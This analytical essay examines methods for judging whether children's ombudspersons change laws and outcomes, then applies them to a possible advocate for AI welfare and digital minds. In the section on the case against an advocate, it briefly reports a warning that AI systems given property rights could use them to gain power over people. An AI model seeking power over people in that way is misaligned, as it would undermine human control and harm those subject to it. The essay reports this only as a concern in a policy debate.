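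In Denmark, too, politicians proposed both a ban and a children's ombudsman before either became law. While the Left Socialists were proposing a ban, a 1985 proposal in the Folketing for an ombudsman cited the good experience in Norway.

The order of events in the Nordic countries is another reason to suspect a common cause. If offices were the main reason for bans, they should usually have come first. Norway and Denmark created an office before passing a ban, while Sweden and Finland passed the ban first, and all four ended up with both. A shared political culture that favours children's rights would explain this pattern better than an effect of the offices, though the offices may still have had some effect.

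However, a government sympathetic enough to children to create an ombudsperson may still not ban smacking, which is politically much harder. The Children Act 2004, which created England's commissioner, restricted the defence of reasonable punishment but kept it for the mildest form of assault.

Some governments might create an office to avoid harder reforms. Gerd Kirste, a Conservative, argued in the Norwegian debate of 1981 that an ombudsman would have little or no effect but would let politicians seem to be doing something, and at worst could disguise the real problems. If she was right about some governments, they created an office because they were unwilling to pass laws such as a ban on corporal punishment. Comparing countries with and without an office could then make ombudspersons look less effective than they are.

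## Attributing laws and child outcomes to an advocate

Sympathetic governments tend both to create ombudspersons and to pass the laws that ombudspersons want, so a simple comparison between countries can't separate the ombudsperson's influence from the government's. Researchers can do this more reliably by examining a single decision closely enough to find out why the people who made it chose as they did. They can also compare the change in places that gain an office with the change in places that don't, though nobody seems to have done this for children's ombudspersons.

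### Contribution analysis in six steps

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, devised contribution analysis for programmes that are impractical to test with an experiment. In *Contribution analysis*, Mayne (2008) argued that evaluators can get reasonable evidence of a programme's contribution by checking the theory behind it and considering other influences. BetterEvaluation's guide, also titled *Contribution analysis*, divides the method into six steps. They might apply as follows to the Dutch child package, the bundle of goods and services for poor children that the ombudsman proposed in 2013.

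1. Evaluators state the question, for example whether the ombudsman's report helped packages to spread. They also judge whether an office of that size could plausibly have mattered, and may stop if it couldn't.
2. They write a "theory of change", an account of how the report was supposed to work. Perhaps local officials heard of the proposal, saw it as an affordable answer to child poverty and persuaded their councils to pay. The evaluators also list other influences, such as the extra money that the state promised for poor children.
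3. They collect the existing evidence for each link, including press coverage and counts of packages.
4. They write a first "contribution story" and look for its weakest link. Here that is probably the link between hearing of the proposal and deciding to spend money on it.
5. They gather new evidence on that link, perhaps by reading the council papers of thirty municipalities and interviewing the officials who wrote them.
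6. They revise the story, and return to earlier steps if it is still weak.

BetterEvaluation describes a case somewhat like an ombudsperson's. Two forestry research centres wanted to know whether they had improved forest management in the Congo Basin, where other people made the rules. The evaluators interviewed 65 people, reviewed 130 documents and carried out three case studies. They concluded that the centres had mattered most through national management standards and the criteria for certifying timber companies, a finding that a list of the centres' publications would not have revealed.

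The evaluators did not estimate how much worse the forests would have fared without the centres. BetterEvaluation considers their method unsuitable for determining whether, or how much, a programme caused an outcome. The method can therefore support a claim of contribution but not of attribution.

### Evidence that a claim must pass, and evidence that only it predicts

Process tracing is a stricter way to examine a single case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of "diagnostic" evidence, which helps to tell one explanation from another. Beach, a political scientist, and Raimondo, a World Bank evaluator, recommend it for work that is hard to quantify, such as research and building institutions.

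An evaluator first needs a detailed account of what might have happened. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group suggests describing the events and what each activity might have contributed, then exploring how each contribution could have happened, and finally breaking the account into episodes of interaction between particular people. One episode for the child package would be the state secretary's decision to promise extra money. The evaluator would want to know who briefed her office, what the briefing recommended and which reports it cited.

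The next step is to test the account, for example the claim that the ombudsman's report led a particular municipality to set up its package. For this to be true, the municipality must have made its decision after the office first suggested the idea. A package from 2011 would refute the claim, while one from 2015 would be consistent with it but prove little, because the new state money could also explain that date. Collier calls this a hoop test because failing it rules a claim out, but false claims can also pass.

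In a smoking-gun test, researchers look for evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false. An example would be a memo, written before the state had offered any extra money, in which a local official proposes a package and gives the ombudsman's report as the reason. Finding the memo would strongly support the claim, but failing to find it would weaken the claim only slightly, because officials often don't write down where they got an idea.

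This table uses invented probabilities to illustrate the difference. In both rows, we start by giving the claim a 50% chance of being true.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim if we find it | Probability if we don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

If the claim were true in 100 municipalities and false in another 100, we would find a memo in 30 of the first group and 2 of the second. So 30 of the 32 memos, or 94 percent, would come from municipalities where the claim is true.

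Collier lists two other tests. Straw-in-the-wind evidence, such as a local newspaper article about the report, slightly raises or lowers our confidence in an explanation. Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, but BetterEvaluation notes that evaluators rarely have it.

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on the claim it is used to support. The copied wording in the Danish bill is strong evidence that the Children's Council helped to write the ban, but only weak evidence that Denmark would not have passed a ban without the Council.

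### Putting odds on the child package

The research firm that studied the Dutch packages linked the ombudsman's report directly to the state secretary's promise of extra money. How confident should that make us that the report helped bring about the promise?

Suppose that before reading the firm's conclusion, we thought the report was as likely to have helped as not. Suppose also that the firm had a 90 percent chance of making this link if the report had helped, and a 20 percent chance if it hadn't, since the timing or the officials it spoke to could have misled it. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 20, or 4.5. Multiplying even odds by 4.5 gives odds of 4.5 to 1, or a probability of about 82 percent that the report helped.

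All of these inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If we had started with a 20 percent probability that the report helped, the same evidence would raise it to 53 percent. If the firm had a 45 percent chance of making the link wrongly, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and a starting probability of 50 percent would rise only to 67 percent.

Even the 82 percent is only the probability that the report contributed, whether it was necessary or helped with something the government would have done anyway. If we start by assuming these two possibilities are equally likely, the calculation looks like this.

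| Possibility | Probability before | Chance that the firm makes the link | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state would not have promised the money without the report | 25% | 90% | 41% |
| The report helped, but the state would have promised the money anyway | 25% | 90% | 41% |
| The report played no part | 50% | 20% | 18% |

Contribution is now fairly likely, at 82 percent, but attribution is still less likely than not. The firm would have made the link in both of the first two situations, so its conclusion doesn't help us distinguish between them. Ten more witnesses who remembered the report on the state secretary's desk wouldn't help either. We would need evidence of what the ministry would have done otherwise. A draft budget from early 2013 that already included the money, for example, would count strongly against attribution.

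The name "child package" is even weaker evidence that the report caused the spending. The office introduced the name, so its spread is good evidence that the office's idea reached municipalities. But a municipality that would have funded a scheme for poor children anyway might well have picked the name that others were using. Suppose a scheme had a 90 percent chance of carrying the name if the report caused the spending, and a 75 percent chance if the municipality would have spent the money anyway. The likelihood ratio would be only 1.2, which would raise a 50 percent probability that the report caused the spending to about 55 percent.

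The two ratios can be multiplied to gain a little more confidence only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. The firm may have linked the report to the money partly because the office's phrase was already so familiar, in which case multiplying would count the same evidence twice.

Rival causes can also act together, as the ombudsman's report and the state's extra money may have done. Collier's 2019 addendum points to newer research on rival explanations that combine in this way.

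The Independent Evaluation Group has already used process tracing to look for the policy consequences of a major World Bank diagnostic report several years after its publication. A children's ombudsperson could commission something similar for one or two reports a year. The main obstacle would be getting access to ministries' drafts and briefings, which contain the most useful evidence. The Welsh government would not let evaluators interview its ministers.

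### Comparing changes in places with and without an office

Process tracing can explain one decision, but not whether children generally do better in places that have an ombudsperson. For this, the natural method is difference-in-differences, which uses a simple subtraction:

Estimated effect = change in places that gain an office − change in places that don't

In the imaginary case, the share of siblings in care who met monthly rose by 25 percentage points in the country with an ombudsperson and by 18 in its neighbour, so the ombudsperson's estimated effect was 7 points.

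The subtraction removes any constant difference between the two groups, which solves part of the common cause problem. If some regions have always been kinder to children, that affects their figures both before and after an office opens, so it cancels out. But the subtraction doesn't remove the effect of a new government that opens an office and hires more social workers in the same year.

The method depends mainly on the "parallel trends" assumption that, without the offices, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers usually check whether the groups were changing at the same pace for several years before the offices opened. Similar earlier trends make the assumption more plausible but don't prove that the trends would have stayed similar.

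It is hard to tell what a children's ombudsperson has changed, because governments often create the office in response to a crisis. Of ten American offices that O'Neill studied for a 2011 dissertation, eight opened in the aftermath of children's deaths, according to *Child Protection Ombuds*, a review for Idaho's legislature (Bartlett, Bailey and Moss, 2024). Suppose a state averages 20 such deaths a year. By chance alone, it will have 28 or more in about one year in twenty. If it opens an office after a year with 28 deaths and then returns to its average, deaths will fall by 29 percent even if the office does nothing. The crisis may also have led the state to hire staff or replace a director, which would improve services with or without an ombudsperson.

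Other assumptions could fail too. If a ministry improves its services before the office opens, to avoid an embarrassing first report, the baseline would already include some of the effect. Regions without an office might copy reforms from those with one, which would make the offices look less useful than they are. When offices open in different years, researchers have to avoid treating places that have long had one as if they had none.

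The United States looks like the best place to try this. *Child Welfare Ombudsman Offices Provide System Oversight* (Adams, Inman and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US health department, found that Rhode Island had a child welfare ombudsman by 1979 and that at least 45 states and the District of Columbia had some kind of office by April 2026. Because the offices opened at different times, researchers should be able to make many comparisons between states that had one and states that did not yet. But they would first have to agree on what counts as an office. Three earlier reviews, completed within about four years of each other, found offices in 49, 39 and 41 states. About one in eight of the 68 offices in the 2026 review was part of the agency it oversees and not independent of it.

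No difference-in-differences study of a children's ombudsperson seems to exist anywhere. Adams and colleagues found only four evaluations or audits of American offices, and all dealt with process, such as whether the office had met its legal duties. The audits in Massachusetts and Connecticut found full compliance. A study in Minnesota found that few young people in foster care used the state's office. The fourth, by a youth advisory board in Ohio, praised the ombudsmen's approach but described parts of the system that still didn't respond to young people's needs.

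Adams and colleagues say these evaluations demonstrate success at improving child welfare processes. That is generous, because an office can fulfil all its own duties while the agency it oversees stays the same. They are more careful elsewhere, calling for causal research and acknowledging that linking offices to children's safety would be methodologically difficult. They think researchers could measure changes in agencies' behaviour more rigorously.

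The same review describes better data on people in nursing homes and similar facilities, who also depend on others to speak for them. Every American state has an ombudsman for these residents, and all the ombudsmen report to one national system in the same format. One study found that care improved slightly when their funding increased, with the share of residents on antipsychotic drugs and the share in physical restraints each falling by just over 1 percent. A state that increases this funding may also be improving its nursing homes in other ways, so the ombudsmen may not have caused all of the improvement. But the study did measure what happened to residents, and nothing similar exists for children.

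### Statistics on general human rights institutions

The most closely related statistical work is on national human rights institutions, public bodies that promote and protect everyone's rights. Many are commissions or ombudspersons, and some contain a children's department. Research on them has grown so much that the Danish Institute for Human Rights (2018) devoted part of a literature review to studies that track the institutions' impact over time.

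Wade Cole and Francisco Ramirez published one of these studies in 2013. It covered more than 120 countries from 1981 to 2004, according to an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Education, where Ramirez taught. Reported torture, unlawful killing and arbitrary imprisonment rose at first in countries that created an institution, and fell only after about five years. Cole and Ramirez found no improvement in civil and political rights such as voting and free speech.

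Ramirez thought the early rise came from better reporting, and compared it to the increase in complaints after a company introduces a sexual harassment policy. This is reasonable, but abuse might actually have risen in some countries, for example if the government created the institution during a period of unrest. The reports alone can't distinguish more abuse from better reporting.

Their most surprising conclusion was that the government's sincerity made no difference. Indonesia's dictator, Suharto, set up a commission in 1993, just before an international conference on human rights, and filled it with generals. The commission nevertheless began to identify prisoners held without a clear charge or trial, and abuses had fallen five years later. If this case is typical, the Norwegian politician who feared in 1981 that an ombudsman would merely let politicians seem active was too pessimistic,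 because even an office created for show can come to act independently.

Indonesia is a poor illustration, though, because 1998, five years after 1993, was also the year Suharto fell from power. The end of a dictatorship explains a fall in abuses at least as well as a commission does. Argentina, the article's other example, has a similar problem, because its record worsened during an economic downturn and improved under a new president. Some of these coincidences should even out across 120 countries, but not if new institutions and reforms tend to happen at the same time.

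Linos and Pegram (2017), in *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?*, asked what makes some institutions more effective than others. They combined statistics on institutions around the world with case studies, including one of Peru's ombudsman. Their data included each country's wealth, trade, armed conflicts and level of democracy, which reduces the risk of crediting an institution's design for the effects of wealth or peace. They concluded that formal safeguards in an institution's founding rules contribute greatly to its effectiveness, even under authoritarian governments. The power to handle complaints was particularly useful because it helped institutions build broad support.

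These results are useful to a government that has already decided to have an institution. They compare institutions with each other, so they don't show how a country would have done without one. A government that wants an institution to work may also both give it strong safeguards and listen to it. If so, the effect attributed to the safeguards would come from the government's attitude.

Neither study is a good guide to the size of a children's ombudsperson's effect. Cole and Ramirez found improvement on issues where nearly every country claims to agree, but none where governments are less committed. Most of what children's ombudspersons ask for, such as more social workers or a ban on smacking, costs money or divides voters. The Dutch evaluators' impression that their office did better on sympathetic topics fits this pattern. The benefit of complaints may also not fully carry over to children's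 ombudspersons, because children can't vote for a party that defends the office, as adults helped by a human rights commission can.

### Why children's outcomes are harder still

The evaluators in the Netherlands, Wales, England and Croatia did not measure whether the ombudsperson's office made children safer, healthier or happier. No country has good statistical evidence on this question.

Deaths are among the most reliable outcomes to count, but they are fortunately rare. Take a province in which about 20 children known to child protection services die each year. It opens an ombudsperson's office, which really does cut deaths by 10 percent, to 18 a year. Researchers normally want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that exists (80 percent power) and no more than a 5 percent chance of announcing one that doesn't (the 5 percent level). If the number of deaths varies only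 by chance, the expected number of deaths they need in the period before the office opens is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.9) ÷ (0.1)² ≈ 1,490

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The 1 + 0.9 reflects the random variation in the earlier and later periods, and the 0.1 is the size of the fall. At 20 deaths a year, it takes about 75 years to reach 1,490 deaths, and the researchers would need another 75 years after the opening.

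| True fall in deaths | Expected deaths needed before the opening | Years needed before, and again after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 2.4 |
| 25% | 220 | 11 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 75 |
| 5% | 6,120 | 306 |

This simple comparison also assumes that nothing else affects deaths over 150 years. Adding a similar province without an office would help account for other causes, but that province's deaths also vary by chance, so the comparison would need nearly twice as many years of data, about 145 on each side.

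A study of a single office could therefore detect only a dramatic effect on deaths, which few ombudspersons could expect because their reforms often reach only a small group. If a reform halves deaths in a group that accounts for a tenth of the total, the overall number falls by 5 percent, which would take more than 300 years to detect. Studying that group alone would be much quicker, but with two deaths a year in the group, researchers would still need about 24 years of data from before the reform and 24 from after.

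Pooling data from many places would help far more. Fifty provinces of this size would have 1,000 deaths a year between them, so with fifty similar provinces for comparison, about three years of data before the offices opened and three years after could be enough. All the provinces would have to count deaths the same way, and the offices would have to be similar enough for an average effect to be meaningful.

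Researchers could also choose a more common outcome, such as reported injuries. British Columbia's office receives thousands of these reports a year, enough for a statistical test. But, as in Ontario, the figures depend on how much people report as well as how much harm occurs, so an office that persuaded staff to report more injuries could look harmful.

Better measures are outcomes that don't depend on reports to the authorities, such as school attendance, hospital admissions for serious injuries, and regular surveys of children in care that began before the office opened. An office that works on twenty subjects may still have little effect on any one of them, and researchers who test all twenty should expect about one positive result by chance.

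### Harms that never happen

Some of an office's successes may leave no trace. Suppose a civil servant drafting rules for children's homes includes a paragraph that would let staff lock teenagers in their rooms at night. She then remembers that the ombudsperson will read the draft, expects a critical press release and deletes the paragraph. The office has protected hundreds of teenagers without making a recommendation or knowing that the paragraph existed.

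There is some evidence that the prospect of scrutiny changes behaviour. According to Adams and colleagues, Kansas's child advocate reported 23 cases that ended well through the agencies' own procedures, and thought the "mere presence" of an inquiry encouraged agencies to find solutions faster. The agencies might have solved some of these cases anyway, and the claim comes from the office itself. A better example comes from Northern Ireland, where the health department found £1.2 million for speech therapy after the commissioner threatened a formal investigation. We know about it only because the threat was explicit and the two sides negotiated.

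Contribution analysis and process tracing usually start from a change someone has noticed, so they will miss most prevented harms. A statistical comparison could detect them as a lower rate of harm, but as the example of deaths shows, it would often need more data than a single office can supply. Interviewers could ask officials, anonymously, about plans they had dropped or softened because of the ombudsperson. Comparing early and late drafts of regulations could confirm some of their answers.

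An office with no results to show can also conveniently claim that it prevented bad policies. An ombudsperson who deters every bad plan will have few scandals to expose, but so will one who does nothing in a country with well-run ministries. Outsiders have no reason to assume that the office prevented much unless it can point to a draft that changed or an official who remembers changing it.

### Can a record of contribution reveal failure?

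Given these difficulties, Imanian and Thomas advised offices to document how they had used their unique powers instead of trying to isolate their impact. There is a good case for this approach because most offices are small, and spending a third of the budget on evaluation would leave much less for their other work. Ombudspersons also depend on charities and ministers, who may not welcome an office taking sole credit for shared successes.

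The objection is that such a record can hardly ever show that an office has failed. Suppose an office campaigns for 20 laws and parliament passes four, all of which it would have passed anyway. An evaluator who studies those four will find submissions, meetings and perhaps a grateful quotation from a minister, and can write a plausible account of how the office contributed to each law.

The way evaluators use contribution analysis can make this worse. In an article introducing its *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice*, the Independent Evaluation Group explains that evaluators keep refining their first theory in light of the evidence until it becomes the "explanation of change", rather than treating it as a hypothesis to test. This is a sensible way to understand a complicated event, but a theory that evaluators may rewrite after seeing the results is unlikely to fail. If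 evaluators also drop cases at the first step because a significant contribution looks implausible, the published analyses will mostly concern successes.

Defenders can reply that a good contribution analysis includes a serious search for other explanations. BetterEvaluation's conditions for an adequate story include evidence that the expected chain of results occurred and an assessment of other influences. If an evaluator finds that the ministry drafted the law before the ombudsperson mentioned it, the evaluator should conclude that the office didn't contribute to the draft. The objection therefore applies more strongly to records kept by the office's own staff than to an evaluation by an outsider who is free to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

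With little extra work, offices could make failure easier to detect. Before a campaign starts, they could write down what evidence would show that it had not worked. They could also let an outsider choose which campaigns to evaluate, including those that went nowhere, much as Melton did in Norway. In the imaginary case of the 20 laws, the evaluator would find that the office had held just as many meetings about the 16 laws that failed, so the meetings would no longer appear to explain why the other four passed.

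An office could test some of its routine work with an experiment. If it has time to visit only 40 of 80 similar children's homes this year, it could choose the 40 by lot and then ask children in all 80 the same questions about how staff treat them. Comparing the two groups' answers would allow the office to estimate what a visit achieves, but not what it achieves by persuading a minister.

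## What an advocate for digital minds could expect to achieve

Digital minds are AI systems and other computer-based systems that have, or might have, interests that matter morally. Nobody has shown that any current system has such interests, and according to *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban on the creation of digital minds?*, even people who work on AI welfare tend to doubt that any does. If some did, they would, like children, have no vote and little access to courts or lobbyists. No public office seems to exist to speak for digital minds, so the record of children's ombudspersons is one of the better guides to what such an office could change.

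How much this matters depends partly on how likely such systems are. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a paper with recommendations for AI companies, gives an example with three conditions. The ability to feel must be enough to matter morally, certain computations must be enough to produce feeling, and AI systems must soon perform those computations. If the conditions have chances of 90, 50 and 50 percent, which the paper describes as reasonable, the combined chance is 22.5 percent. If each has a 25 percent chance, the combined chance is about 2 percent, which the paper describes as still too high to ignore. All these inputs are judgements, and multiplying them assumes the conditions are independent.

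In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle. Some of these experts study digital minds for a living, so they may be more inclined than other experts to think such minds are possible.

### Who would speak for an AI system

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that existing AI systems generally can't defend any interests they have against their makers and users, and so would depend on human advocates. They want at least the largest AI organisations to name someone to represent these interests, which could at first be a small part of that person's job. They think the role should gain funding and independence over time and that government regulation should eventually follow, though they thought it was too early to call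 for regulation.

They also suggest an equivalent of child protection services, because someone could mistreat a digital mind on a private computer without anyone noticing. Such a service would have much more power than a children's ombudsperson, because child protection workers can intervene directly.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* recommends that leading AI companies immediately appoint an AI welfare officer. The officer could see information and make recommendations in major decisions, but couldn't set company policy alone. The role resembles that of a children's ombudsperson, but the officer would be less independent because they would work for the company they advise.

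The paper's models for outside oversight are the committees that review experiments on people and animals, and citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public hear from experts and make recommendations. A review committee can stop an experiment, whereas almost no ombudsperson has comparable power over a ministry. But according to the paper, many researchers find the animal committees too burdensome, and many ethicists find them too permissive.

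At least one company has begun to act. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as calling its model's moral status "deeply uncertain". In August 2025 Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. That November it promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it had publicly released.

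### Attention before laws

People interviewed for the Dutch evaluation mainly credited the children's ombudsman with putting issues on the political agenda. Denmark banned hitting children 15 years after a party first proposed a ban. In its first five years, an advocate for digital minds should likewise expect invitations to give evidence and perhaps a few changes in company policy, but no law that protects AI systems.

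Publicity could also lead legislatures to act against digital minds, a risk that children's ombudspersons rarely face with children. Several American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI, meaning the ability to hold legal rights and duties. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022, four of which had become law by September.

| State | Ban on legal personhood for AI |
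|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since April 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Passed by the House in March 2026, but not among the four laws in September |
| Ohio | Bill pending |

Ohio is unlikely to pass any AI regulation before its lawmakers' December deadline, according to Trau (2026, *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*). The state's bill would go further than a ban on personhood by declaring AI systems "non-sentient".

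Publicity helped prompt at least one of these laws. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists among the sponsors' reasons companies that appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who tried to run chatbots for office. An advocate who made headlines by demanding rights for a chatbot could give other legislators a similar reason.

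*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on these bills, reports virtually no organised opposition and little input from experts on AI or consciousness. An advocate could supply both, but probably wouldn't have changed the result in Tennessee, where the vote was 93 to 2 in favour, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy.

AI Frontiers expects the four laws to have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no legal rights to lose. The laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. An advocate in these states could still publish reports and advise companies. The advocate could also propose protective rules, since cruelty laws protect animals without making them legal persons, but could hardly go to court in an AI system's name.

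### Cheap and specific requests

In British Columbia, recommendations to a single ministry were most successful, so an advocate for digital minds should probably focus on requests that one company could meet at little cost. Forethought's *Project Ideas* similarly says that significant progress on how AI companies treat digital minds is feasible.

One such request is to store AI systems instead of deleting them, so that people could later revive them and improve their lives. Bostrom and Shulman think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1 percent as much on this as on running the system. A company that spent $5 billion a year on running its models would spend $5 million a year on storing them.

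Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights meets part of this request. Bostrom and Shulman would prefer to preserve the final state of every running copy, or at least enough information to reconstruct it. It is unclear whether their proposal influenced the company. They note that stored models are also useful for history, research and AI safety, so a company might keep them without any concern for the models' welfare.

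Expensive requests are much less likely to succeed. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* doesn't ask companies to promise to halt development if they cross certain lines, and it notes that a company can be sued for damages over unsafe AI but may not be over poor AI welfare. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* predicts that companies will by default maximise profit, whatever the effect on digital minds.

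An advocate would also have far fewer companies to approach than the Dutch ombudsman had municipalities. If it asked five companies for the same change, and each independently had a 10 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agreed would be about 41 percent.

### Clients who attract little sympathy

If the Dutch ombudsman's staff were right that recommendations do better when people sympathise with those affected, an advocate for most AI systems would find it hard to get recommendations adopted. *Digital Minds*, a research agenda, cites a 2021 survey by Martínez and Winter in which only about a third of American adults accepted or leaned towards legal personhood for sentient AI. The question assumed that the AI could feel, which an advocate would struggle to show. Some respondents who did not favour personhood might still support weaker protections.

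Being unable to speak doesn't always prevent legal recognition. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah, which deny personhood to AI, have also adopted laws declaring that embryos are people. Legislators' moral and religious views seem to matter more here than whether an entity can ask for help.

Animal welfare law offers a more hopeful comparison. In a 2021 scientific review, Jonathan Birch and colleagues concluded that octopuses, crabs and related animals had a realistic chance of being sentient. Later that year, according to *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, the UK government expanded its animal welfare law as they had recommended. It did so even though few people feel as close to a crab as to a dog. The order of events doesn't prove that the review caused the change, but an advocate could reasonably start with a similar review.

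Sympathy could also lead the advocate to focus on the wrong clients. A companion chatbot with a warm voice will attract more concern than a program that checks invoices, even if both run on the same model. An office that relied on public complaints would therefore hear mostly about the chatbot. Bostrom and Shulman warn against judging moral status by appearance, and imagine a "spreadsheet agent" that shares relevant properties with a sentient animal.

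### Gains that are easy to reverse

A company could remove an AI welfare officer even faster than Ontario closed its child advocate's office, because no legislature would have to vote. It could also drop a voluntary policy after a bad quarter or a change of chief executive.

An advocate could give priority to preventing losses that nobody can undo. If a company stops publishing welfare assessments, publication can resume later, but nobody can revive a model after the company has deleted every copy. An agreement to deposit retired models with an outside archive would therefore protect them better than the company's promise to keep them on its own servers. The archive would need strong security, since a stolen model could be dangerous.

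### Why nobody could check the final step

Researchers who want to know whether monthly visits help siblings in care can ask the siblings. A language model will also answer questions about how it feels, but *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* warns that its answers may only reflect patterns in its training data or the feedback people gave it. If a company trained a model to describe itself as content, the share of contented answers might rise from 40 to 95 percent even if nothing had improved for the model. Bostrom and Shulman similarly worry that a designer could build a digital mind to give its consent.

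The main alternative is the marker method, in which scientists look for features that make sentience in an animal more likely and express the result as a probability. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* recommends adapting this method to AI, with more weight on how a system is built than on how it behaves, but accepts that the first frameworks are unlikely to be reliable. Even a good estimate of the probability that a system can feel wouldn't show whether a new policy made it feel better or worse.

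It is also unclear how to count an advocate's clients. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. Bostrom and Shulman think that running a program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once, but someone who disagreed might count all the copies as a single client. The number of digital minds a policy helped could therefore depend on how the copies were counted.

We could therefore follow an advocate's influence as far as changes in company practice, but not to changes in digital minds' lives.

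### The case against an advocate

Pope Leo XIV (2026) told AI scientists in a speech on 30 October, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, that machines are tools, not persons. He warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity" (English wording from Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*).

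This is a serious objection to personhood. Suppose an AI agent empties a pensioner's savings account by mistake. If the agent were a legal person with no money, the company that sold it might tell her to sue the agent. AI Frontiers acknowledges this risk, though it opposes the bans as premature. It adds that AI systems could use property rights to gain power over people. It also describes the opposite view, held by researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who think that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could help the law hold those systems accountable.

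The objection is weaker against an office that can only advise, because the pensioner could still sue the company. But a company could misuse even an advisory office. For example, if a regulator ordered it to delete a dangerous model, the company might reply that its welfare officer had advised against deletion. An advocate could guard against this by staying out of disputes over liability and publishing every case in which its advice would benefit the company financially.

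Leo XIV also says that AI systems have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain. If he is right, the advocate has no one to represent, and its budget would be better spent on something else, perhaps a children's ombudsperson. Supporters can reply that they are insuring against a possible harm, but if the chance of that harm is 2 percent, there is a 98 percent chance that the money will protect no one.

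Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft's AI division, feared that people would believe in "the illusion of AIs as conscious entities" so strongly that they would campaign for AI rights, according to eWeek's *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks*. An office with an official title could strengthen that belief just by existing. Publishing low probabilities of AI consciousness as prominently as high ones would help, but an advocate who needs public support would be tempted not to.

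### A five-year evaluation plan

Anyone who opened such an office anyway could avoid many of the problems that weakened the evaluations of children's ombudspersons, but they would have to start most of that work before the office opened.

In the preceding year, outside researchers would record, as a baseline, whether each of 20 AI companies had a welfare officer, kept its retired models and published welfare assessments. They would also ask what each company already planned to do, so that the office couldn't later take credit for it. They would complete the baseline with a public opinion survey and a list of relevant laws.

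The office could then choose ten of the 20 companies at random and approach the others only after two years. Suppose five of the first ten adopted a measure in that time and two of the others did. If the office had no effect and those seven companies would have adopted the measure anyway, random selection would still put at least five of them in the first group about 17 percent of the time. The result would be encouraging but far from conclusive. Companies in the second group might also copy those in the first, which would hide some of the office's effect.

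Before opening, the office would publish dated predictions. The probabilities here are only illustrative, but they reflect the expectations above.

| Prediction | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A legislative committee asks the office for evidence | End of year 2 | 80% |
| A company carries out a cheap recommendation it had not planned | End of year 3 | 60% |
| Companies fully carry out at least half of the recommendations | End of year 5 | 20% |
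| A new law protects the interests of AI systems | End of year 5 | 3% |
| The office closes or loses half its budget | End of year 5 | 25% |

Independent forecasters could also estimate the chance that a company would carry out each recommendation within five years without the office. If their estimates averaged 15 percent across 20 recommendations, they would expect companies to carry out three without the office. If companies carried out eight, the office might be responsible for about five.

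The forecasters could be wrong, so they should also make predictions about 20 similar measures that the office doesn't recommend. If they gave those measures a 15 percent chance too and companies adopted six, their forecasts would have been too low, and the adoption of eight of the office's recommendations would be much weaker evidence of its influence.

Outside judges would decide whether companies had carried out each recommendation, using a rule published in advance. They would need to test what companies do as well as read their policies. For example, to check a promise to keep retired models, they could pick three at random and ask the company to run them. The judges would have to sign confidentiality agreements, and the office would need the companies' consent unless a law gave it a right of access.

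The office would also keep a public list of every recommendation and how it was received, including refusals and failures to reply. The list would include backfires, such as a bill whose sponsor cited the office as a reason to restrict AI personhood. Someone outside the office would choose which campaigns to examine closely.

The evaluators should report the effect on AI systems themselves as "unknown" rather than use the number of policies as a substitute. They could keep the relevant records in case someone develops a better measure of welfare. Before the office opens, the funders could also agree to close or redesign it if, after five years, companies have carried out no more of its recommendations than the forecasters expected without it.
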